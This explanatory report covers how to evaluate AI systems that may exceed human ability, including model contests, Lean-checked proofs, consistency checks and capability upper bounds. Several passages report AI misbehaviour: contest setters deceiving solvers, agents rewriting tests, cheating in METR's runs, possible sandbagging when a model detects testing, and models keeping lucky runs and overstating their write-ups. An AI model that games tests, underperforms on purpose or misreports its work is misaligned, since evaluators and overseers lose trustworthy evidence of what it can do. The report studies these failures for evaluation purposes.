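
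Solvers in this contest predict the answer the setter committed to, which may be false. In an extra run where models could reason at length, one setter asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". Qwen 3.7-Max then answered 0.5 to be safe. Another setter kept asking whether the current year was 2025 or 2026, always committing to "yes", and Kimi K2.7 learned to answer "yes" whatever the question. A model can therefore rise in the ranking by deceiving others more often, without getting better at the programs. Han and colleagues regard understanding other agents as part of intelligence, and it may well be.

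Claude Opus 4.8 lost places for the opposite reason. It ranked third as a solver but fifth overall in the program version. It added comments to 92 percent of its programs, explained the computation step by step in 70 percent, and committed to the true answer 97.5 percent of the time. The solvers mostly agreed on the output, so its average reward as a setter was only 0.086, about half of what a meaningless question earns with one overconfident solver on the panel. The model may not have tried to make its programs confusing, which would be another failure of elicitation, so an evaluator can't conclude from this result that it was unable to write hard ones.

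The two contests that included both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put them in opposite orders:

| Model | Place in The Token Games (18 models) | Place in SepaRank's program version (11 models) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 7 | 3 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal at the top, since the order was statistically clear in both contests. The models used their highest reasoning settings in The Token Games and their lowest in SepaRank, so each order may be right for its own conditions. The contests also rewarded setters differently, which could explain the reversal too.

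SepaRank has other weaknesses. A setter can join many small questions into one. If one solver is 99 percent sure of each part and another 95 percent, they hardly differ on a single part, but their probabilities for fifty parts together are about 61 and 8 percent. Han and colleagues think this may be a fair way to make a question harder. Some setters asked whether the solver's own player name was on a list, so the correct answer depended on the solver. Models also copied questions that had worked before. Among English questions, the share of duplicates rose from 3 percent in the first five rounds to 20 percent in the last five.

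### What agreement with benchmarks can prove

The main evidence for SepaRank is its correlation of 0.94 with the models' average score on existing benchmarks. This agreement is useful, because a contest that put GPT-4o-mini above GPT-5.5 would clearly be measuring something else. But with only 11 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.98. The models also range from GPT-4o-mini to some of the strongest of the time, and almost any sensible test will separate those. It would be more informative to know how well the two rankings agree among the top five, where SepaRank is supposed to help.

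A larger problem is that people wrote the benchmarks' answer keys. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that a useful question must be too hard for current models, have a definite answer, and take a person only reasonable effort to write. As models improve, fewer questions meet all three conditions. Making problems longer doesn't help much, because it often adds ambiguity faster than difficulty. The correlation is therefore evidence only that SepaRank works on models that people can still test. Hoeflin had the same problem with the Mega Test, whose norms relied on tests with lower ceilings.

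Agreement in the lower range is still a reasonable first requirement. But if SepaRank and the benchmarks begin to disagree about stronger models, the correlation from 2026 won't show which to believe. The benchmarks may have reached their ceiling, or the models may have become better at deceiving each other. Han and colleagues also made agreement with benchmarks one of their three design goals, so it is weaker evidence than agreement they hadn't aimed for.

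The program version allows a better check, because a computer can run a program whose output no person could predict. The organisers could score solvers against the real output and see whether the ranking changes. This would work for models well beyond human ability, though only on programs that finish within SepaRank's two-second limit on processor time. The check isn't possible for questions in English that nobody can answer.

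Other contests don't use questions with set answers. In *Agent Island*, 49 models played 999 games of cooperation, conflict and persuasion, and GPT-5.5 was far ahead of the rest. Each game has a single, definite winner, but it is less clear which other tasks the results would predict performance on.

### How far ahead, and at what?

A ranking doesn't measure how far apart systems are in any unit outside the contest. GPT-5.5 also entered The Token Games at a low reasoning setting, and its rating fell from 1445 to 739, but the share of valid puzzles it solved fell only from 97.6 to 89.3 percent. It lost most of its points because about two-thirds of the puzzles it wrote came with a wrong solution. A reader couldn't tell from the two ratings alone how much less useful the model was at the lower setting. Chess ratings have the same problem. Stockfish 17.1 is rated nearly 3800 in fast games and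 about 3600 in slower ones, although it plays better with more time.

Ratings can also stay the same while every system improves. If all the models in SepaRank improved greatly, their average score would still be about zero. Evaluators can partly solve this by keeping an old model in the contest. A stored copy of GPT-5.4 is a better reference than a chess champion because it will play as well in ten years as it does now and will always be available for a match. New models will eventually beat it every time, and evaluators will then have to link them to it through intermediate models, which would introduce the errors that Kominek found in chess. Even with a reliable link, evaluators would learn only how often a new model beats an old one at setting and solving puzzles.

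A ranking doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. The worst of ten strong models may be able to help someone build a weapon even if the best of ten weak ones can't. Two models could also swap places because one learned to write trickier Python, with no change in what either could do in a laboratory or a computer network. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, an evaluator has to test it on tasks from a cyberattack and count how many it completes.

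## What do solved problems prove when people can check the answer but could not find it?

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. That number is 2⁶⁷ − 1, so he had shown that it isn't prime. The multiplication takes a careful person less than an hour. Cole reportedly said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays.

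The audience only had to check the multiplication. They didn't have to be able to find the factors themselves, or know how many other people could have. People can test a system that is better than they are in the same way, when an answer is easier to check than to find. A correct answer sets a lower bound on what the system can do, without a human baseline. It shows that the system can do that task, but doesn't place the system on a scale. If many people have tried an open problem and failed, it is probably very hard, but nobody can say how hard.

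### What the computer checks and what people have to read

A long proof is much harder to check than a multiplication. On 20 November 2026 Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a colleague had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models.

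A formal proof spares people most of this reading. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects every step. The kernel checks human and AI proofs the same way, whether or not anyone understands the argument.

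People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one the author announced. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's last theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

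Buzzard's example is two lines long, and any expert would catch the mistake. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of its definitions determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He also looked at the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

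### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced such a proof for four dimensions, three of space and one of time. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half, still open, is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has mass above zero.

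OpenAI announced two other major results the same day and gave each of the three a committee of outside experts. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the committees are meant to understand and verify the proof, explain it to others, check which earlier work it used, and decide how to release it. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chairs the five-member Yang–Mills committee.

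*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee's statement of 25 November (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer can check whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues reported that they were comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the formal theorem was at first a bit too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They then wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed. OpenAI's claim was therefore right, but the theorem it had offered as evidence was not enough to establish it.

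Douglas and colleagues also found that the construction rests on earlier work that OpenAI had not properly credited. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, has worked on rigorous constructions of quantum fields since the 1960s, so the committee had the expertise to notice. Missing credit is unfair to the people who did the work, and an evaluator who doesn't know how far they had already got will overestimate how much the system did by itself.

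The committee has accepted much less than OpenAI announced. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes a wider claim that covers quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of the strong force) and extensions of the Standard Model of particle physics. On 25 November the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material and marked all of it unassessed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

For numbers s above 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum

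ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which would tightly limit how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude on mathematics for months, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no explanatory paper. Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking it the same day. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code compiled without errors and used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes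 and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds.

The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified both the statement and the proof. People had much less to read than in the Yang–Mills case. The hypothesis takes one line of Lean, and it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where specialists had vetted it before any proof existed. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that line exactly.

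The remaining worry was a bug in the kernel. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers that year, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The community ran several checkers written by different people because these were unlikely to share a bug, much as Pouillet had compared different kinds of thermometer. One of them, Breitner's own con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound.

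This proof also builds on a great deal of human work. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that on a first look the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

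It is harder to tell how much Alpöge contributed. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the system. A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage thinks Alpöge may be better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill and how much from better models and more computing power, but expects both contributed.

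### This system, with this help and this budget

An evaluator could therefore certify that a Claude model, guided for months by a specialist, produced a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The certificate wouldn't show what the model would have done without the specialist or with a less able partner. According to Torres, most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Those results are less famous but are better evidence of what a system can do alone.

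The certificate should also state how many agents worked on the problem and for how long. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents for an earlier proof about the equations of fluid flow. If they all ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one agent about a century. A customer who runs one agent for an afternoon shouldn't expect a similar result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the write-up narrowed the original claim. The certificate should therefore describe the published theorem, not the announcement.

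Companies publish their successes but often not their failed attempts. Torres reports that OpenAI's October release contained 377 results. If the model attempted 500 problems, it solved about 75 percent of them, but if it attempted 10,000, it solved less than 4 percent. The study of 100 open conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose for itself is more informative about reliability because it reported the 75 that remained open.

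Selective reporting weakens proofs less than other kinds of evidence. Suppose 1,024 programs each guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions about the future. On average, one will get all ten right, and publishing only its answers can make it look brilliant. Random guessing will almost never produce a long proof that a checker accepts. A proof picked from many attempts is as good a lower bound on a system's ability as one from a single attempt, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds.

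Even a success on a single attempt, with nothing hidden, would be weak evidence of a system's success rate. At the 95 percent confidence used earlier for Claude Opus 5's 24 Olympiad solutions, it would rule out only rates below 5 percent. Evaluators also can't repeat the test on later systems, which may have learned the published proof. They would need other open problems of similar difficulty, and nobody knows how to identify those in advance.

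Inferring a general level of ability from a proof is even less justified. Cox made this kind of inference when she estimated IQs from famous people's achievements, but her raters could read about a whole life rather than a single result. Mathematics is also one of the fields where a computer can check answers to training problems, so the Riemann proof is poor evidence that the same model can run a company or choose a cancer treatment.

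### An exam set by the AI

*Measuring ASI* proposes a test called AI's First Exam, in which the AI examines people. The system writes questions that nobody can answer, even experts with search engines and other AI models. It must have the answers, and people must be able to verify them easily once they see them. According to the paper, any system that manages this is "obviously an ASI", an artificial superintelligence.

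The essay's author tried it on two models in February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's problem was to find a 20-word sentence that the model had made up. The first letters of the words had to spell the start of a quotation from Alan Turing, and the letters had to add up to given totals in Scrabble points and in character codes. The problem hides an answer without requiring much knowledge, and a solver who found a different sentence with the same totals would be marked wrong. The key also has a small error, since the character codes in the printed sentence add up to 14,016. They reach the stated 14,048 only if the first letter is lower-case.

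Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that it said followed a secret rule, then found while writing the key that the first word broke the rule. It also gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem it couldn't solve, nine months before the proof that Alpöge produced with a Claude model.

Anyone can build a problem around a hidden solution, as models did in contests against each other. The author accepted this obvious objection and added a fourth rule, which requires the system to work out the answers to its own questions when it can't see the key. The change helps a lot. For example, a reader had suggested asking people to factorize a 2,048-bit number. If a fresh copy of the system could factorize the number without being given the primes, it would have an ability that no person is known to have, no matter who had set the question.

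Even with the fourth rule, a pass doesn't prove superintelligence. In the early sixteenth century, the Italian mathematician Scipione del Ferro found a way to solve a type of cubic equation and kept it secret. He could have set an exam that nobody else in Europe could pass, solved it without an answer key, and let anyone check his answers by substituting them into the equations. He would have passed AI's First Exam because he knew one method that others didn't. The essay calls a pass an upper bound, meaning a picture of what success looks like, but in this report's terms it is a lower bound on ability in one subject.

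Showing that people can't answer a question is also hard. Somebody has to recruit experts and pay them to try, and experts who give up after a week might have succeeded after a month. Old open problems are better because mathematicians have already spent years on them, and because nobody could have planted a solution in a question that Riemann asked in 1859.

Human examiners may do better with problems built from a solution they keep hidden. Someone who multiplies two large secret primes and gives an AI system the product can reliably check its answer, even though no person could find the primes from the product alone. Success would show only that the system can factorize large numbers, and failure would show very little, because the task may be impractical at any level of ability.

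### Counting crashes

Most work doesn't end in a proof, but some of it has measurable results. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen recommends judging a system by how well it accomplishes its task whenever possible. It is easier to see who won a chess game than to judge one move, and a bank can measure a fraud-detection system by the money it saves. Other things can affect the result, though. If sales rise after a shop installs a recommendation system, a promotion may be the cause, so the shop needs a trial in which only some customers get recommendations.

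Driverless cars, another of Manheim's examples, show what such a count can miss. In a hypothetical case, one company's cars drive 250 million miles and have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The comparison is with ordinary drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A car could prevent many crashes just by always paying attention, so the figure wouldn't show that the company's cars drive better than the best human drivers, or even than an average driver who is sober and alert. It would also measure the whole service, including the sensors, maps and staff who help remotely.

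The figure also wouldn't show whether the cars reduce deaths. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect about three over 250 million miles, which is too few to measure a reduction with any precision. A count of injury crashes would leave out near misses, such as one of the cars driving into a construction closure and stopping just short of the workers.

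This measure also has a ceiling, because no car can have fewer than zero crashes. Suppose two companies' cars each drive a distance over which human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes. One company's cars have 20, which is 98 percent fewer, and the other's have 10, which is 99 percent fewer. Chance could still explain the difference, and as cars get safer, they have to drive farther before anyone can tell which company's are better.

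### Finding errors without an answer key

When nobody can prove an answer correct or wait to see how it turns out, evaluators can look for contradictions between a system's answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). If two answers can't both be right, an evaluator knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing which.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" first applied its checks to chess. In a position with no pawns and no castling, the pieces move the same way in every direction, so a mirror image of the board is equally good for each player. Yet a chess engine far stronger than any person sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. This showed that the engine had made an error, without a grandmaster having to judge which evaluation was right.

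Language models made similar mistakes when they forecast future events. The answers in this table are invented, but they illustrate the kinds of check involved:

| Check | Answers | Why they can't all be right |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 60% that a law passes, 55% that it doesn't | The two must add up to 100% |
| Rewording | 30% for one wording, 45% for another with the same meaning | It is the same event |
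| Order in time | A 100-metre record of 9.50 seconds in 2030 and 9.55 in 2035 | A record can't get slower |
| Conditional chances | A is 50% likely, and B 40% likely if A happens; B is 50% likely, and A 80% likely if B happens | The chance of both is 20% by the first pair and 40% by the second |

GPT-4 failed the third kind of check when it forecast that sports records would improve and then worsen. In another test, on legal decisions, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record.

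*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) develops the forecasting checks further and measures how bad a contradiction is by the profit a trader could make from it. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a sure profit of at least 20 cents. Models with fewer contradictions also tended to forecast more accurately, so the measure gives an indication of forecast quality before the outcomes are known.

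Consistency checks can't show that any answer is correct. A chess program that rates every position as even would pass all the mirror tests, and a forecaster with a coherent but false picture of the economy could pass every check in the table. Huyen describes an experiment in which GPT-4 graded other models' answers. Adding examples to its instructions raised the consistency of its grades from 65 to 77.5 percent, but the researchers acknowledged that it might be making the same mistakes every time. The link between consistency and accuracy could also weaken if developers train models to pass these checks, because a model can remove a contradiction by changing the right answer to match the wrong one.

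The method is still valuable because it can reveal failures in a system that no expert could correct. A contradiction shows that the system got something wrong, though the error may be trivial, whereas a proof can show only that the system succeeded at something.

### When the system cheats

All of this assumes that the system did the task. An AI agent asked to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program, and an automatic grader may give it full marks. Hoeflin couldn't watch the people who took his IQ tests at home, but evaluators can record everything an agent does. A shortcut is still hard to recognise in a long record, especially if the work is beyond the people reading it.

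Suppose a model gets full marks in 90 percent of its runs on a benchmark. If it cheated in 1 percent of the runs, it succeeded honestly in at least 89 percent. If it cheated in 60 percent, it may have succeeded honestly in as few as 30 percent. Evaluators can't subtract a cheating rate measured on other tasks, because the rate may differ between tasks. They have to look for cheating on the benchmark itself, and they will count only the cases they recognise.

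Formal proofs leave few ways to cheat. A system could change a definition so that the theorem becomes easy, or exploit a bug in the checker. The people who verified the Riemann proof tested for the first by comparing the theorem with Mathlib's own statement, and for the second by running several independent checkers. They ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Evaluators have no comparable tests for a business plan or a medical diagnosis.

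## Can anyone certify that a system's ability stays below a given level?

A single correct proof shows that a system can prove a theorem, but even a hundred failed attempts leave the question open, because the next one might work, or the system might succeed with clearer instructions, better tools or more computing time. Most users never need an upper bound on a model's ability, but its developer does, because it has to judge before release whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or could break into well-defended computers by itself.

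### What sixty failures leave open

Suppose a model makes n independent attempts at some kind of task and fails every time. If its real chance of success is p, it had a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of failing them all. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The lower limit of 88 percent for Claude Opus 5's 24 Olympiad solutions came from the same calculation, with successes in place of failures.

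| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | nearly 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Sixty failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of 5 percent, and at that rate 100 attempts would almost certainly include a success. This matters most for tasks like hacking, where attackers can see whether an attack worked and keep trying. To show that their chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5 percent, an evaluator would need about 5,800 failures in a row. A low success rate is less useful to someone who can't tell a good plan from a bad one without months in a laboratory.

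The attempts also have to be independent. If the 60 failures are ten attempts at each of six tasks, and the model either can or can't do each task, the evaluator has learned about only six tasks. The upper limit on the share of such tasks the model can do is then 39 percent. This limit applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model that fails all 60 attempts to break into web servers may still be able to break into phones.

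### When a failure doesn't count

The formula treats each failure as evidence of the system's limits, but a failure may be the evaluator's fault. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to speed up a kernel, a small piece of code that does heavy calculation. Its best result was 190 times faster than the starting code with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup takes an expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. An evaluator with only the standard scaffold would have placed the model below the 8-hour level, even though it could pass the 40-hour level.

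Scores also depend on how much computation a model uses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 55 percent at its lowest effort setting and 65 percent at its highest. Bugs can matter as well. While testing a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to reading 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, even if they could handle a million. The company repeated the tests on Opus 4.6, and its conclusions did not change.

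Safety training can also make a model look less able than it is, because a refusal counts as a failure. Anthropic therefore ran some biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 on a version without that training, but even that version occasionally refused. A model that can tell it is being tested might also do badly on purpose. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 seems largely able to tell when it is being tested, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

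METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. Research & Development World reports three results: about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's usual rule; 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, if they are left out; and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

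METR usually counts an attempt that involved cheating as a failure. That is cautious for a lower bound, since a model that cheated hasn't shown that it can do the task. For an upper bound, the cautious choice is to count the attempt as a success, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust, so its conclusion that the model was below OpenAI's highest danger threshold for AI self-improvement must rest mainly on other evidence.

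### Tests that a dangerous model should pass

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that define dangerous levels of ability and link them to stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. No short test can measure that directly, so Anthropic chose tasks that any model with that ability should be able to do. A model that failed them was below the threshold, and one that passed needed a closer look.

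Testing models on fairly easy tasks is a good way to get an upper bound on their ability, because failing such a task is stronger evidence of inability than failing a very hard one. The method stops working once models pass those tasks.

| Test | Mark to reach | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 300× (40 hours of expert work) | 190×, or 427× with the experimental scaffold | 399× |
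| Forecasting a time series (lower is better) | 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× (4 to 8 hours) | 34× | 52× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 (4 hours) | 21 | 31 |
| Writing a compiler for a new programming language | 90% of complex tests (40 hours) | 66% | 77% |
| A second set of research tasks | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Anthropic already considered most of these tests saturated for Opus 4.6. Two months later, it wrote that the set no longer provided evidence that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold. The compiler test is an exception because Mythos Preview scored below the test's mark. But Opus 4.6 had done slightly worse on that test than its predecessor, which scored 69 percent, so a 13-point gap is weak evidence for a claim about a whole job.

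The same thing happened in cybersecurity. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic concluded that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress. It had no formal threshold for hacking at the time, so it promised harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse.

### Sixteen members of staff

The research tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey to decide whether Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. It asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of work on scaffolds and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful on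 reflection. It published the result that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds serious problems with this survey. The least alarming answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so all 11 could have put the chance at 40 percent. The survey's title and opening lines told staff that the company would use it to rule the threshold in or out. Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers implied high risk, and one of them never directly said that the model was below the threshold. METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1 percent.

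The sample would be too small even if the survey had none of these faults. By the formula for failures, even if none of 16 randomly chosen people said yes, up to 17 percent of the whole staff could still believe that the model can replace a researcher. The survey also measures what people believe about the model. METR distrusts such beliefs because it found in its own experiments that developers are bad at judging how AI affects their work.

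METR nevertheless agreed that a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Public use is good evidence because many people with different tools had strong reasons to make the model succeed, but this evidence exists only after release. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was right but described Anthropic's process as breaking down.

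### Judgement and trends

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, but it didn't do so this time.

The decision rested mostly on the judgement of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, who had talked to staff and watched how they used the model. Anthropic admits that it is hard to explain the basis of this judgement to outsiders. To make it clearer, the company published some examples of the model's failures. In one, a user twice asked the model to check its facts but still found four factual errors in the tutorial it had written. In another, the model ran about 160 more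 experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement.

These failures are in some ways better evidence than a failed test, because they come from people who wanted the model to do the work and knew how to use it. But nobody counted how many times it had succeeded at similar work, so we can't use the failures to put an upper limit on its success rate.

To see whether AI was doubling the pace of its progress, Anthropic also looked at the trend in its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as in the earlier one, depending on where the company divided them. That would seem to put the model close to or over the doubling threshold. Anthropic argued, based on interviews with its researchers, that humans had made the advances behind the faster rise, and said this was the evidence it could least substantiate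 in public. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped running the old automated research tests. To judge Mythos 5.1, it relied mostly on its staff's daily use of the model, but also on the trend and a new test called CoBench. In CoBench, the model gets the company's records up to a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. METR found Mythos 5.1 below expert level on the two tasks that required the most judgement. This evidence is stronger than a survey, though CoBench is the kind of test that models have kept outgrowing.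 In its risk report a month earlier, Anthropic had said it was less confident than before that the risk was low.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also report that their models are below some thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches High, the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds for AI self-improvement. FutureSearch reports that Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its levels for AI research as "not reached". Such a label doesn't show whether the model fell far short or just missed. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, described many tests without giving the results.

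### A bound that aged before publication

Epoch AI has tried to measure research ability more directly, by testing whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people devised after the model's training data ended (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test used SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

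Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous count. But its method slowed training, and the figure was 15 percent when compared at similar training times and without the parts that broke the task's rules. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, and both write-ups made the work look better and more original than it was.

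The study is good evidence that these two models couldn't routinely do such research on that budget, but weak evidence that they never could, because it used only one human method. A model that could match one in three published methods would still fail a test that used only one of them two times out of three.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Because these models knew the method, their results don't show that they are more inventive than Sol. Their failure to match SDPO is more informative, because a model that can't get the full gain from a method it knows would probably not have got it by inventing the method. Owen and Bye infer that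 models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. Setting a new bound on inventiveness will require a new paper for each generation of models.

Upper bounds on ability go out of date in other fields too. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models, Neon and Carbon, got much better at a board game over ten plays, which no earlier model had managed. An evaluator who had tested every earlier model could have truthfully reported that models barely learned from practice at this game. A bound can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, as when a better scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's speedup. A certificate should therefore state the model version, the tools, the budget and a date after which someone has to repeat the tests.

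### Forecasts and margins

Developers can try to bound a powerful model's ability before training it. They usually train smaller models first. Evaluators can test these because they still fail some tasks and experts can still mark their answers. Suppose models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power score 20, 30 and 40 on some scale, and the danger starts at 65. If each tenfold increase keeps adding 10 points, a model trained with 1,000 units will score 50. If past forecasts were wrong by at most 8 points, the developer can expect a score of 58 or less and go ahead with training.

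The 7 points between 58 and 65 are a safety margin. Anthropic has also used margins. Its survey allowed for three months of better tools, and it deliberately set the 0.6 mark on its second set of research tasks low, so that a model scoring below it would be clearly short of the threshold.

The objection is that the forecast and the margin both extrapolate. The forecast assumes that ability will keep rising along the same line, and the margin assumes that future errors will be no larger than past ones. Both assumptions can fail even when the underlying ability improves smoothly. Consider a task with 20 steps, all of which have to go right:

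| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A small model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 80 percent of the time has about an even chance of failing 60 attempts in a row. An evaluator might see only failures and then be surprised when a larger model succeeds most of the time. The evaluator can do better by forecasting how reliably a model will complete each step and calculating its success rate on the whole task, but this requires knowing which steps the task involves. That is hard to know for a task nobody has done, such as designing a new kind of cyberattack.

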